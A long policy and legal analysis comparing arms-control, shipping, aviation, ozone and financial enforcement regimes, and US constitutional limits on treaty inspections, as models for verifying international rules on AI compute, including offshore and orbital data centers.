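Companies that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts must report their figures to their governments, which pass them on to the OPCW. Its inspectors then make routine visits to declared plants, according to the NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*. Before the pandemic, they inspected about 240 industrial sites a year. Most belonged to private companies, so private ownership has not seriously hindered routine inspection where governments have the legal power to make owners cooperate.

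### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than the nuclear agreements in dealing with suspected violations. Under Article IX, any party may request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another party's territory. The requesting state can name any location, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse.

The OPCW's director-general must notify the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. The Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The accused state must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

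The state can also limit what inspectors see, a practice known in the treaty as managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of searching them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. For example, if a company keeps an unrelated secret process behind a locked door, the state might let one inspector look inside or take an air sample. The United States has reserved a broader power to refuse inspections on security grounds.

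Afterward, the inspectors report the facts and how well the inspected state cooperated. The Executive Council decides whether anyone has violated the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to help pay for the inspection.

In almost thirty years, no state has requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one has to accuse another publicly and may have to reveal its intelligence sources. If the suspect cleans the site before the inspectors arrive, they find nothing and the accusation looks false. The accused can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's military sites.

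Governments have found less confrontational options than challenge inspections. They can ask each other to explain suspected violations, and the accused must respond within 10 days. In 2018 Britain invited the OPCW to identify the nerve agent used against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. The OPCW also investigated chemical attacks in Syria for years without anyone requesting a challenge inspection there. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in April 2021 the treaty's parties suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia and China had vetoed proposed Security Council sanctions over such attacks in 2017.

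Some diplomats argue that challenge inspections deter cheating even if nobody uses them. That is possible but hard to prove, and the deterrent probably weakens the longer nobody requests one. Inspectors practice these inspections in exercises but have never carried one out in a country that was trying to hide something.

### Two voting rules

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 reverses the chemical rule by requiring at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council to approve an inspection. Nobody has used this rule either, because the treaty is not in force. Nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification.

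| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Executive Council | 41 | 51 |
| If nobody votes | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop it | 30 to start it |
| Time for the Council to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| An abstention helps | The accuser | The accused |

The difference matters most for governments that would rather not take sides. Under the chemical rule, 11 members can keep an inspection from being blocked by not voting, since the remaining 30 are too few to stop it. Under the test ban rule, 22 members can prevent an inspection by not voting.

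The test ban's threshold of 30 votes out of 51, about 59 percent, would mean 21 votes on the IAEA's 35-member Board. Under that rule, the Board's June 2025 finding on Iran would have failed, because it received only 19 votes, with 11 abstentions. The June 2026 resolution on Iran received exactly 21 and would just have passed.

During the test ban negotiations, China wanted inspections to require a two-thirds majority because it feared that other governments would use them for spying. The Western powers wanted a lower threshold, and the 30-vote requirement was a compromise. China's fear had some basis, since American intelligence used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi government. But a high threshold also protects a violator with many allies. The chemical rule seems better suited to finding cheaters, although its history suggests that an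 easy vote does not make governments willing to request inspections.

### How far the pattern fits compute

The accounting could work well for AI chips because each chip is a separate object with a serial number, whereas nuclear operators have to weigh powders and liquids. A data center could serve as a material balance area. If its books showed 1,000 H100s at the start of the year, 200 deliveries and 50 removals, inspectors should find 1,150. If they found 1,140, the operator would have to explain the missing ten.

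Private ownership would not prevent this, just as it does not in the chemical industry. The host state would need a law requiring operators to register chips and open their records. Norway already has a basic registration requirement for data centers, while Malaysia was only considering a monitoring law in November 2026.

The NPT's exemption for existing nuclear powers would be a poor model for AI compute rules. More than half of the world's computing capacity may be in the United States, according to an industry estimate that Richardson and colleagues used, and China has many of the remaining data centers. A treaty that exempted both countries from inspections would miss most of the chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention's equal duties would fit better, though they would require the United States and China to open sites that they consider vital to their security.

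Remote use is a harder problem. People who want to make sarin or enrich uranium need someone at the plant, and they have to move the product to use it. A developer in China can train a model on chips in Malaysia and download it. International inspectors who counted those chips could miss this as easily as an American end-use check could.

Article VII of the chemical convention offers a partial answer by making states responsible for their nationals abroad as well as for people on their territory. Under a similar clause, Malaysia would have to police the owner and the building, and China would have to police the developer. An inspection might then need two requests, one to Malaysia for the machines and another to China for the developer's records. If China had not joined the treaty, only the request to Malaysia would be possible.

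AI compute differs from nuclear material and chemical plants most in how quickly it can be turned to a forbidden use. The IAEA plans its inspections around the time a state would need to turn its material into a bomb, which ranges from about a week for weapons-grade metal to as much as a year for low-enriched uranium. A chemical plant that switches from pesticides to nerve agents has to change its equipment and may leave traces for years. A computing cluster can switch from answering customers' questions to a forbidden training run within minutes, with no visible change to the hardware.

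Suppose that a treaty banned training runs above 10^25 FLOP and used the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection timetable. A state would get 12 hours' notice and could take another 108 hours to open the site, for a total of five days. In that time, 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. A developer could therefore start a banned run when the notice arrived and finish it before inspectors gained access.

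Managed access would make a compute treaty even harder to verify. Logging off the computers is a reasonable precaution in a chemical plant, where they are usually irrelevant to the inspection, but in a data center they hold most of the evidence. The treaty would need some way to check what the machines had done without exposing customers' data or model weights. Inspectors could adapt the Resende compromise by measuring electricity use and network traffic around the chips without reading the data they process. Such measurements might show that a large training run was likely, but not its exact size or purpose.

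Inspections can enforce a limit on the number of chips much better than a limit on training runs. A chip count changes slowly, and hiding thousands of servers takes space, power and time. A limit on chips also caps how much anyone can compute, much as a limit on nuclear material caps the number of bombs. To enforce a limit on each run, inspectors would need continuous monitoring, like the cameras and seals that the IAEA leaves at nuclear sites. Chips that reliably counted their own computation could provide that monitoring, but they do not exist yet.

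Punishing violations of a compute treaty would be at least as difficult as punishing Iran has been. The Security Council failed to act against Iran in 2026 because Russia and China objected. The most important parties to a compute treaty would be the United States and China, which both have vetoes on the Council, so each could block sanctions against itself. The snapback procedure avoided that problem for Iran by making sanctions the default. But Iran was a weaker state that wanted relief from existing sanctions, and neither of the two largest AI powers seems likely to accept such a default.

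## How shipping, aviation, ozone and finance rules are enforced between states

Governments can enforce common rules without the Security Council or a large international inspectorate. In shipping, aviation, ozone protection and finance, they mostly act against each other's ships, airlines, goods and banks, usually by refusing entry or trade at their own borders. International law permits such refusals much more readily than searching a building abroad.

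| Field | Who sets the standard | Who enforces first | Who acts if that state fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | International Maritime Organization, a UN agency | The flag state, which registers the ship | The states whose ports the ship visits |
| Aviation | International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency | The state that licenses the airline | The states the airline wants to fly to |
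| Ozone | The parties to the Montreal Protocol | Each party | The parties together, through aid, warnings and trade limits |
| Finance | Financial Action Task Force | National regulators | The task force lists the state, and other governments and banks respond |

### Flag states and port states

Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), a flag state must inspect its ships, certify them and punish violations. On the high seas, no other state normally has jurisdiction over those ships. Shipowners can choose their flag, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 percent of the world's tonnage, most of it foreign-owned.

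The convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state. But the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has held that other states may not disregard a ship's nationality even if they think the link is missing. The tribunal's president, Heidar (2026), explains in *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping* that the requirement is a duty on the flag state to control the ship after registration, not a condition for registering it. Critics say this reading supports "flags of convenience", which are registries open to foreign owners. Some of these registries supervise their ships poorly.

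Port states make up for much of this weakness. A ship in port is on the port state's territory, so officials can board it and detain it until the owner repairs serious defects. The main safety and pollution treaties also require port states to give ships registered in non-member states "no more favourable treatment", so an owner cannot avoid the standards by registering the ship there.

The Paris MoU, an agreement between the maritime authorities of 26 European countries and Canada, coordinates these inspections. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), officers carried out 16,474 inspections that year. They found defects in 9,879 of them, detained ships 688 times and banned ships from the region's ports 19 times. The group also ranks flags by their ships' records over three years. Officers detained the ship in 1.3 percent of inspections of Norwegian-flagged vessels and 32 percent of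 inspections of Cameroonian-flagged ones. Open registries can also have good records, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands are all on the group's white list.

The Paris MoU's detention rate rose from about 3 percent in 2019 to 4.18 percent in 2025, and the organization found no single cause. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* records 35,546 inspections, the most in its history, and a falling detention rate. Neither system covers ships that pass along the coast without entering a port. The Paris MoU is increasingly worried about these ships, and about "false flags", where a ship claims a registration it doesn't have.

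Unlike the general law of jurisdiction, the convention also decides which state's prosecution takes priority in some cases. A port state may prosecute a foreign ship for illegally discharging oil on the high seas. If the flag state brings corresponding charges within six months, the port state must suspend its case, unless the flag state has repeatedly failed to enforce the rules or a coastal state has suffered major damage. The rule for collisions, adopted after the *Lotus* case, is stricter and bars the port state from prosecuting at all.

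A compute treaty could borrow the pollution rule. If Malaysia charged a Chinese developer over an illegal training run, China could take over the case within six months, but it would lose that right if it repeatedly let such developers go unpunished.

### Aviation audits and bans

The Chicago Convention of 1944 gives each state control of its own airspace. A state must recognize another state's safety certificates only if they meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). National authorities, not ICAO, license airlines. Since 1999 ICAO has audited these authorities, scoring each on the share of ICAO's requirements it meets.

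ICAO (2025) put the worldwide average at 67.71 percent at the end of 2024. Accident investigation was the weakest area, at 56.05 percent. Nine "significant safety concerns" remained unresolved in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Governments can also delay audits. In a separate ICAO program on security, they asked to postpone about 30 percent of audits between 2022 and 2024. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) lists 20 safety audits and related activities in 2025, with seven postponements. The safety program recorded 2,862 new findings that year and closed 985.

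ICAO can publish a safety concern about a state but cannot ground its planes, so other states impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, does its own assessments of foreign aviation authorities. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and until September 2023 Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but not add new ones. US airlines could still expand on the same routes, so the safety measure also gave them a commercial advantage.

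The European Union can ban every airline from a country whose aviation authority cannot meet its international duties, according to the European Commission's *EU Air Safety List*. Flymag, an aviation news site, reports that 154 airlines were on the list in June 2026. Of these, 126 came from 16 states with inadequate oversight, 22 came from Russia, and the EU banned the other six for their own failings.

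The European Commission argues, plausibly, that countries improve their oversight to stay off the EU Air Safety List, but improvement can be slow. The Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) announced the removal of all Kyrgyz airlines from the list after 20 years of progress. States also react differently to the same facts. After ICAO raised a safety concern about Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai flights and the United States downgraded the country, but the EU banned no Thai airline.

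### Aid and trade limits under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member has joined. Each party licenses its imports and exports of these chemicals and reports its figures every year.

If a party exceeds its limit, the treaty's secretariat, another party or the party itself can bring the case to an Implementation Committee of ten parties. The committee normally negotiates a plan with dates for returning to compliance, and the meeting of all the parties approves it. The parties can offer money and technical help, issue a caution or suspend the party's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the chemicals with other parties.

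Russia was the hardest early case in enforcing the Montreal Protocol. In 1995 it told the other parties that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The parties restricted its CFC exports and made international aid depend on its progress. Russia objected to the restrictions but accepted the aid, which helped it close its CFC factories at the end of 2000. Developing countries have received more than $4 billion through a separate fund.

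The protocol also requires its parties to ban trade in the controlled chemicals with states that have not joined, unless those states can show that they comply anyway. This gave governments a commercial reason to join, since staying out would cut them off from their main suppliers and customers. Observers often cite South Korea, which joined in 1992, as an example.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. Atmospheric measurements revealed the largest known violation since the phase-out. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Scientists later used data from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities raided factories, and emissions fell again. AI training releases no distinctive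 gas that a neighboring country could detect, so governments could not check compliance with compute rules this way.

### The Financial Action Task Force's grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It has about 40 members, but its network covers more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026). Experts from other countries evaluate each jurisdiction's laws and how effectively the authorities apply them.

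The FATF can place a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list". The country must then commit to fixing them by agreed dates under closer monitoring (FATF, *grey list*, 2026). Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on a stricter blacklist. The grey list had 22 entries after the June 2026 meeting (Sanction Scanner, *FATF Plenary June 2026*, 2026). In October the task force removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, but kept Vietnam on the list and warned it about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

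The task force cannot fine a country or close a bank. National regulators pass its decisions on to the banks they supervise. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the US Treasury told American banks to consider the changes to the list when reviewing their policies. Banks may then ask customers in a listed country for more paperwork, or stop serving them.

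Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that grey listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of a country's GDP. The exact figure is uncertain because the effects of listing are hard to separate from those of a country's other problems. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker than others to pass laws against terrorist financing that met the task force's standard.

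Critics object that a small group of members judges everyone else. In 2000 and 2001 the Financial Action Task Force blacklisted 23 countries and territories, none of them members. Most non-members now take part through regional bodies, but the members still decide the lists by consensus. They have grey-listed a few of their own, including Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. They have never listed the United States, although a 2016 evaluation gave it the lowest rating for identifying companies' real owners.

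Rivals can also use the Financial Action Task Force's grey list against each other. In 2021 India's foreign minister told party colleagues that his government had helped keep Pakistan on it. Pakistan had real deficiencies, but the remark made the process look less neutral.

### Resolution 1540 and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Two other regimes set common aims and leave enforcement almost entirely to each government. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have "appropriate effective" laws to keep weapons of mass destruction and related materials away from terrorists and other private groups. It binds all UN members, whether or not they agreed to it. A committee collects reports and arranges help for governments that ask, but the resolution doesn't define "appropriate" or set a penalty for weak laws. Almost every state has submitted at least one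 report, but submitting a report shows little about how well a state's customs officers work.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Members agree on control lists by consensus, but the arrangement is not a treaty, and each member decides which licenses to grant. Members report certain refusals to each other, but they can still approve a sale that another member refused.

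The Wassenaar Arrangement would be a weak basis for compute rules. China and Malaysia are not members, and Russia is a member that can block changes to the control lists. In 2024 the United States and several partners adopted matching controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment outside the arrangement, partly to avoid being blocked. Acting outside it was faster, but each government could still change its controls alone.

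### Certifying governments' AI rules

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) combines parts of the shipping, aviation and finance systems into a proposal for AI. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards and certify states instead of companies. To be certified, a state would need suitable laws and the ability to enforce them.

In one version, a government would have to license models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The Malaysian cluster in the earlier example has exactly 1,000 H100s, so it would fall just short of needing a data center license. Its Chinese tenant would still need a license for the model, because the cluster could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month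 at 40 percent of peak speed.

National regulators would inspect the companies. Trager and colleagues chose this partly because international inspectors might learn valuable technical secrets and pass them on. A small country could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for it, but the country's own authorities would impose any penalties. The system would cover only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as all AI except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defense.

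Trade restrictions would enforce the standards. Certified states would ban imports of AI products from uncertified states and of other goods made with that AI, and would stop selling those states chips. In the stronger version, a state could be certified only if its laws imposed these restrictions. Governments would then punish violators by default, instead of having to act to punish them as under most treaties. The researchers warn that this version would be harder to launch, and that if one large market left, other states might drop the restrictions too.

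The proposal avoids the main objection to the US export rules because each government would act at its own border, without needing to claim jurisdiction over chips abroad. If Malaysia lost its certificate, a developer that wanted to sell in certified markets would have to train elsewhere. Malaysia would also have trouble buying its next generation of chips. But the existing cluster could still serve any customer who didn't need those markets.

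The aviation audits suggest that a pass mark for AI would be hard to choose. After 25 years, the average state meets about two thirds of ICAO's requirements. A strict AI standard would exclude much of the world, while a lenient one would certify governments that couldn't reliably supervise a data center. The EU and the task force handle this by listing only the worst cases, but that approach may be riskier for AI, since one poorly supervised site could train a dangerous model.

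Restrictions on AI products would also be harder to apply than port inspections or flight bans, because anyone can download a model without passing through a port or airport. Customs officers also cannot tell which model helped design an imported product, such as a washing machine. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control and expect export controls to evolve. The problem has grown since 2023, as developers, particularly Chinese ones, have released powerful models whose weights anyone can copy. Restrictions on chips remain much easier to enforce.

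Rules are also harder to enforce against powerful states. Banning Kyrgyz airlines does European governments little harm, but cutting off American or Chinese AI would hurt them badly. The task force's treatment of the United States suggests that a certifying body would hesitate to fail its most important member. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the leading AI states, as the IAEA does for advanced nuclear states. That might persuade those states to join, but it would also help them protect themselves.

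The ozone regime paid poorer countries to comply and helped their factories change equipment. The proposed IAIO would offer technical assistance and wider access to safe AI, but the proposal includes no comparable fund. Malaysia would probably want guaranteed access to chips before giving up control over its data centers.

Governments have not created an IAIO, and later proposals have tended to call for closer scrutiny of developers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the plan but recommends a treaty with a compute threshold, audits of models above it, and a network of national AI safety institutes that could pause development. Several of the original researchers have studied how rival governments could verify promises about AI, a problem that certification largely leaves to each state's own regulator.

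The United States has adopted something similar on its own. Its November 2026 chip rule threatens trade penalties against governments that tolerate evasion. The rule resembles American aviation assessments, but it has no equivalent of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to set an agreed standard or hear appeals from the country under review.

### Data centers at sea

A data center on a ship would have a flag state, but within 12 nautical miles of a coast, the coastal state has sovereignty and can enforce its own compute rules. Microsoft's experimental underwater data center, which held 864 servers, lay in British waters off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, so Britain was the host state, just as it would have been on land.

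Between 12 and 200 miles offshore, the coastal state has exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands and commercial installations. A platform anchored there to run AI chips would probably count as an installation. The flag state would have a better claim to control a ship that kept moving, and a stronger one if the ship were beyond 200 miles.

Other governments would then have less freedom to apply their laws than on land. In 1998 Italy had Spain seize the *Norstar*, a Panamanian tanker that sold fuel to yachts on the high seas. The tribunal ruled against Italy in 2019. Heidar explains that applying a state's criminal and customs laws to a foreign ship's lawful activities on the high seas can itself violate freedom of navigation, even if the arrest happens in port. Panama could use this ruling against a foreign government that applied its own compute rules to a data center on a Panamanian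 ship. Panama would first have to show that running a data center is a lawful use of the high seas like refueling, which no court has decided. It also could not sue the United States under the convention, because the United States never joined.

Port inspections would not help much if a ship carrying AI compute stayed at sea and sent its results by satellite. The law on pirate radio suggests a better rule. In the 1960s, pirate stations broadcast to Britain and the Netherlands from ships outside their waters. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea now lets several states arrest and prosecute such broadcasters, including the flag state, the broadcaster's home state and any state that can receive the signal. That provision covers only radio and television, but a compute treaty could similarly give jurisdiction to the developer's home state and to states where people use the model.

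### Data centers in orbit

Companies are also moving computing into space, where sunlight is plentiful. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an H100 chip in November 2025. It has projected that energy will cost a tenth as much in space as on land, according to Mondaq's *Navigating the Challenges of Data Center Growth*. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to put up to a million data center satellites in orbit. In May 2025 a Chinese group launched the first 12 satellites of a planned 2,800-satellite computing network.

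No state can claim territory in orbit. Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives "jurisdiction and control" over a satellite to the state that registers it, as the International Bar Association's *In orbit* explains. Article VI requires states to authorize private space activities and supervise them continuously. The state of registry therefore resembles a flag state, but no port state can correct its failures, because satellites don't normally return to Earth.

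Flags of convenience are harder to arrange in space than at sea. Only a "launching state" may register a satellite. This is a state that launches the satellite, pays for or arranges the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. A company could still set up in a lenient country that agreed to arrange a launch. If the company then sold the satellite in orbit, the new owner's government might not qualify to register it. In that case, the country that first registered the satellite would keep legal control over it, even though foreigners operated it.

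The United States has no specific rules for orbital AI data centers, according to Project DISCO, and its regulators have not settled how existing US law applies in orbit. Bloomberg Law's *'Digital Flag State' Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* proposes treating an American-licensed satellite as US soil for privacy and export controls. But Morgan Lewis' *For Orbital Data Centers, NEPA Could Be the Next Frontier* (2026) reports that the FCC proposed in 2025 to exempt operations in space from environmental review on the grounds that they take place outside US jurisdiction. The two positions are compatible because a state may have jurisdiction over a satellite without applying every domestic law to it.

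American compute rules might not cover chips in orbit. Under a long-standing provision of US export law, launching an item into space is not an export. If Starcloud launched 1,000 H100s from Florida and rented them to a Chinese developer, the November 2026 remote-access rule might not apply, just as it appears not to cover chips in Virginia. Congress could close this gap for American satellites by regulating the rental service directly, because both Article VIII and the company's nationality give the United States jurisdiction.

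Other governments could not lawfully seize or disable the satellites, but they could refuse to let the operator use ground stations or radio frequencies on their territory. They could also estimate the satellites' computing power from the size of their solar panels. An H100 and its share of the server use about 1.3 kilowatts, so 1,000 of them need 1.3 megawatts. Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, and good solar cells convert about 30 percent of it, so the satellites would need roughly 3,200 square meters of panels. Governments can measure panels of that size from the ground with telescopes and radar, but they cannot learn from this who is renting the chips.

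## What domestic constitutions allow an international body to do

A government can agree to admit international inspectors, but its own constitution may prevent it from simply ordering a private data center to let them in. A treaty binds states, and whether it also binds the companies inside a state depends on that state's law. Dutch courts can apply some treaty provisions directly, whereas in Britain a treaty imposes no new duties on companies until Parliament passes an act. American law falls between the two, and it matters most for compute because so much of the world's capacity is in the United States.

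### Treaties that need a statute

The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated a treaty by failing to inform 51 Mexican nationals of their consular rights, and that American courts must review their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. José Ernesto Medellín, who was on death row in Texas for murder, asked for a review, but the Texas courts refused because state law limited repeat appeals.

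The Supreme Court sided with Texas. It agreed that the United States had an international obligation, but held that a treaty becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it or the treaty is "self-executing", meaning its terms show an intention to give it direct legal effect. The UN Charter commits each member to comply with the international court's judgments in its own cases. The justices read this as a promise that the political branches would act in the future. They also held that a President can't use a treaty that is not self-executing to override state law. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, and the international court later found that the United States had breached an order to prevent the execution.

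A compute treaty would probably also require each party to adopt the necessary laws. If the United States ratified the treaty but Congress did not pass those laws, the other parties could complain of a breach, but inspectors would have no right under US law to enter a data center. Even a self-executing treaty would not remove the data center owner's constitutional rights. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court refused to let an international agreement deprive American civilians of a jury trial.

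### Warrants for chemical inspectors

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors needed a warrant to search a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho whose owner had turned them away. Courts make an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, but data centers have no comparable history of regulation.

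Congress had to respect this rule when it implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 1998 implementing act requires federal officials to ask the owner for consent before international inspectors enter. The owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". Officials can then apply to a judge for a warrant, normally without the owner taking part.

A routine inspection needs an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of wrongdoing. The judge must issue it promptly if the government's affidavit shows, among other things, that the site is subject to routine inspection and that the inspectors chose it by the agreed procedure. Frequency is also limited, so that an inspection for the less dangerous categories of chemicals, for example, must not bring the national total above 20 in a calendar year.

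A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant. The government must show probable cause to believe that someone has violated the act, and describe the place and the things it wants to search or seize. The convention doesn't require an accusing state to meet this standard, so a foreign government could make a valid request that an American judge had to reject. The convention's drafters foresaw this problem, and its inspection rules let a state take account of constitutional limits on searches when it arranges managed access.

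It is illegal to willfully block an authorized inspection, but owners may withhold consent, so this ban matters mainly once a judge has issued a warrant. The government can also avoid some disputes by negotiating in advance. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for inspections* allows a facility agreement to set different procedures for a particular site, so an agreement for a data center could specify which rooms and records inspectors may see.

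### The American exceptions

The implementing act lets the President refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The convention contains no such exception. No President has yet had to use this power against a challenge inspection. A similar clause in an act on AI compute would be more damaging, because the Pentagon and intelligence agencies use commercial cloud services, which would give the President a plausible reason to keep inspectors out of many of the largest data centers.

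The act also bars inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to any laboratory abroad. This protects trade secrets, but foreign governments have to trust an analysis done in the United States. In a data center, the equivalent of a sample might be a training log or a copy of a model's weights. A ban on sending weights abroad would be easier to justify than the chemical rule, since anyone with a copy of the weights has the finished product. Inspectors could instead examine the weights on their own computers in a sealed room at the site.

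Another restriction keeps inspectors away from research, financial, pricing and personnel data unless the convention requires access. In a compute treaty, the exclusion of research data could cover nearly every record of a training run, so the treaty would have to list the records that inspectors need. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) suggest that monitoring built into chips should collect only limited information, such as whether a run has passed a threshold, and not the training data. They expect companies to resist even this. In 2016 Apple fought an FBI demand for help in unlocking a suspect's iPhone, but the FBI unlocked it another way before a court could settle how much help the government can demand.

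These exceptions were among the compromises needed to pass the act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*, the Senate made these compromises to protect American industry during inspections. Congress passed the act almost 18 months after the convention took effect, and inspectors did not visit private American chemical plants until 2000. Developers could train several generations of AI models during a similar delay.

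### Compensation for chips and secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. If a treaty required the United States to confiscate chips, the government would probably have to pay their owners. In *Horne* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay for raisins it took from growers to support prices. If H100s were worth $20,000 each, confiscating 100,000 of them would cost $2 billion.

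Limiting what owners may do with their chips would be much cheaper. Courts usually weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the rule. A data center that can't run large training jobs can still run trained models for customers, so its owner would probably lose a claim for compensation.

Inspections also raise an issue of property rights. In *Cedar Point Nursery* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organizers a right to enter farms. But it also said that the government may generally require reasonable inspections as a condition of a permit. Congress could therefore license large data centers and require licensees to admit treaty inspectors.

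An AI company could lose more from a leak of its trade secrets than from the loss of its chips, and American law can treat trade secrets as property. International inspectors normally have legal immunity, so the US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a company sue the US government for property the inspectors take or harm they cause. The government can then try to recover the money from the foreign state responsible. A law implementing international compute rules would need a similar provision, though no realistic payment could make a leaked model secret again.

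### Bond and local crime

Even when Congress passes an implementing law, courts may read it narrowly. Carol Anne Bond repeatedly put toxic chemicals on a woman's mailbox and door handles after learning that her husband had made the woman pregnant. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a court sentenced her to six years in prison.

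The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Bond's conviction in 2014. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act's definition of a chemical weapon literally covered what Bond had done. But the majority required a clear indication that Congress meant to reach purely local crimes, which the states normally prosecute, and found none. It did not decide how far Congress can legislate to carry out a treaty. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Court had said that if a treaty is valid, there can be no dispute about the validity of a law needed to execute it. Three justices in *Bond* would have ruled that the treaty power could not support the conviction.

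A compute act that made it a crime to "use AI chips for a prohibited purpose" might face the same difficulty if prosecutors charged a student for using a gaming computer. A limit on data centers above a stated size would be safer. Congress could also rely on its power over interstate and foreign commerce, since chips and cloud services routinely cross state borders. *Bond* did not test that power, which would probably support most compute rules even if the justices narrowed the treaty power.

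### Decisions made after ratification

A treaty body may want to change the rules as technology improves. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, considered the legal effect of such changes in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The dispute concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had to stop producing and using it by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties approved.

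In March 2004 the parties let the United States use 8,942 metric tons in 2005, of which 7,659 could come from new production and imports. They also said that governments should take existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency allowed the full 7,659 tons without subtracting more for stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the agency had violated the parties' decisions and therefore American law.

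The D.C. Circuit ruled that the decisions were political commitments that American courts could not enforce. If the decisions were law, the judges reasoned, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's approval. They added that if the parties to a treaty on saving fuel later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think American traffic law had changed. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the ruling was narrow because the protocol had no provision making the decisions binding in domestic courts, and the decisions filled gaps in the text instead of interpreting it.

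The court did not decide whether Congress may adopt future "adjustments" to the protocol in advance, because both sides agreed that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments. The parties can use adjustments to tighten the limits on chemicals without a new ratification, and the US Clean Air Act defines the protocol to include them. For methyl bromide, however, Congress tied the phaseout to the protocol "as in effect on October 21, 1998".

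### If the body lowers a FLOP threshold

Suppose a treaty requires government approval for training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and the American statute repeats that number. The treaty body later lowers the threshold to 10^24, and an American company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP without approval. If the treaty makes the new threshold binding, the United States is in breach, but the company has broken no American law, so prosecutors can't charge it. Congress could prevent this by wording the statute differently at the start.

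| Wording of the American statute | Effect of the lower threshold | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number | None until Congress changes the statute | A long breach of the treaty |
| The treaty's threshold "as adjusted" | It binds companies automatically | A court strikes down the delegation to a foreign body |
| An American official must adopt each change | It binds companies once the official issues an order | The official delays or refuses |
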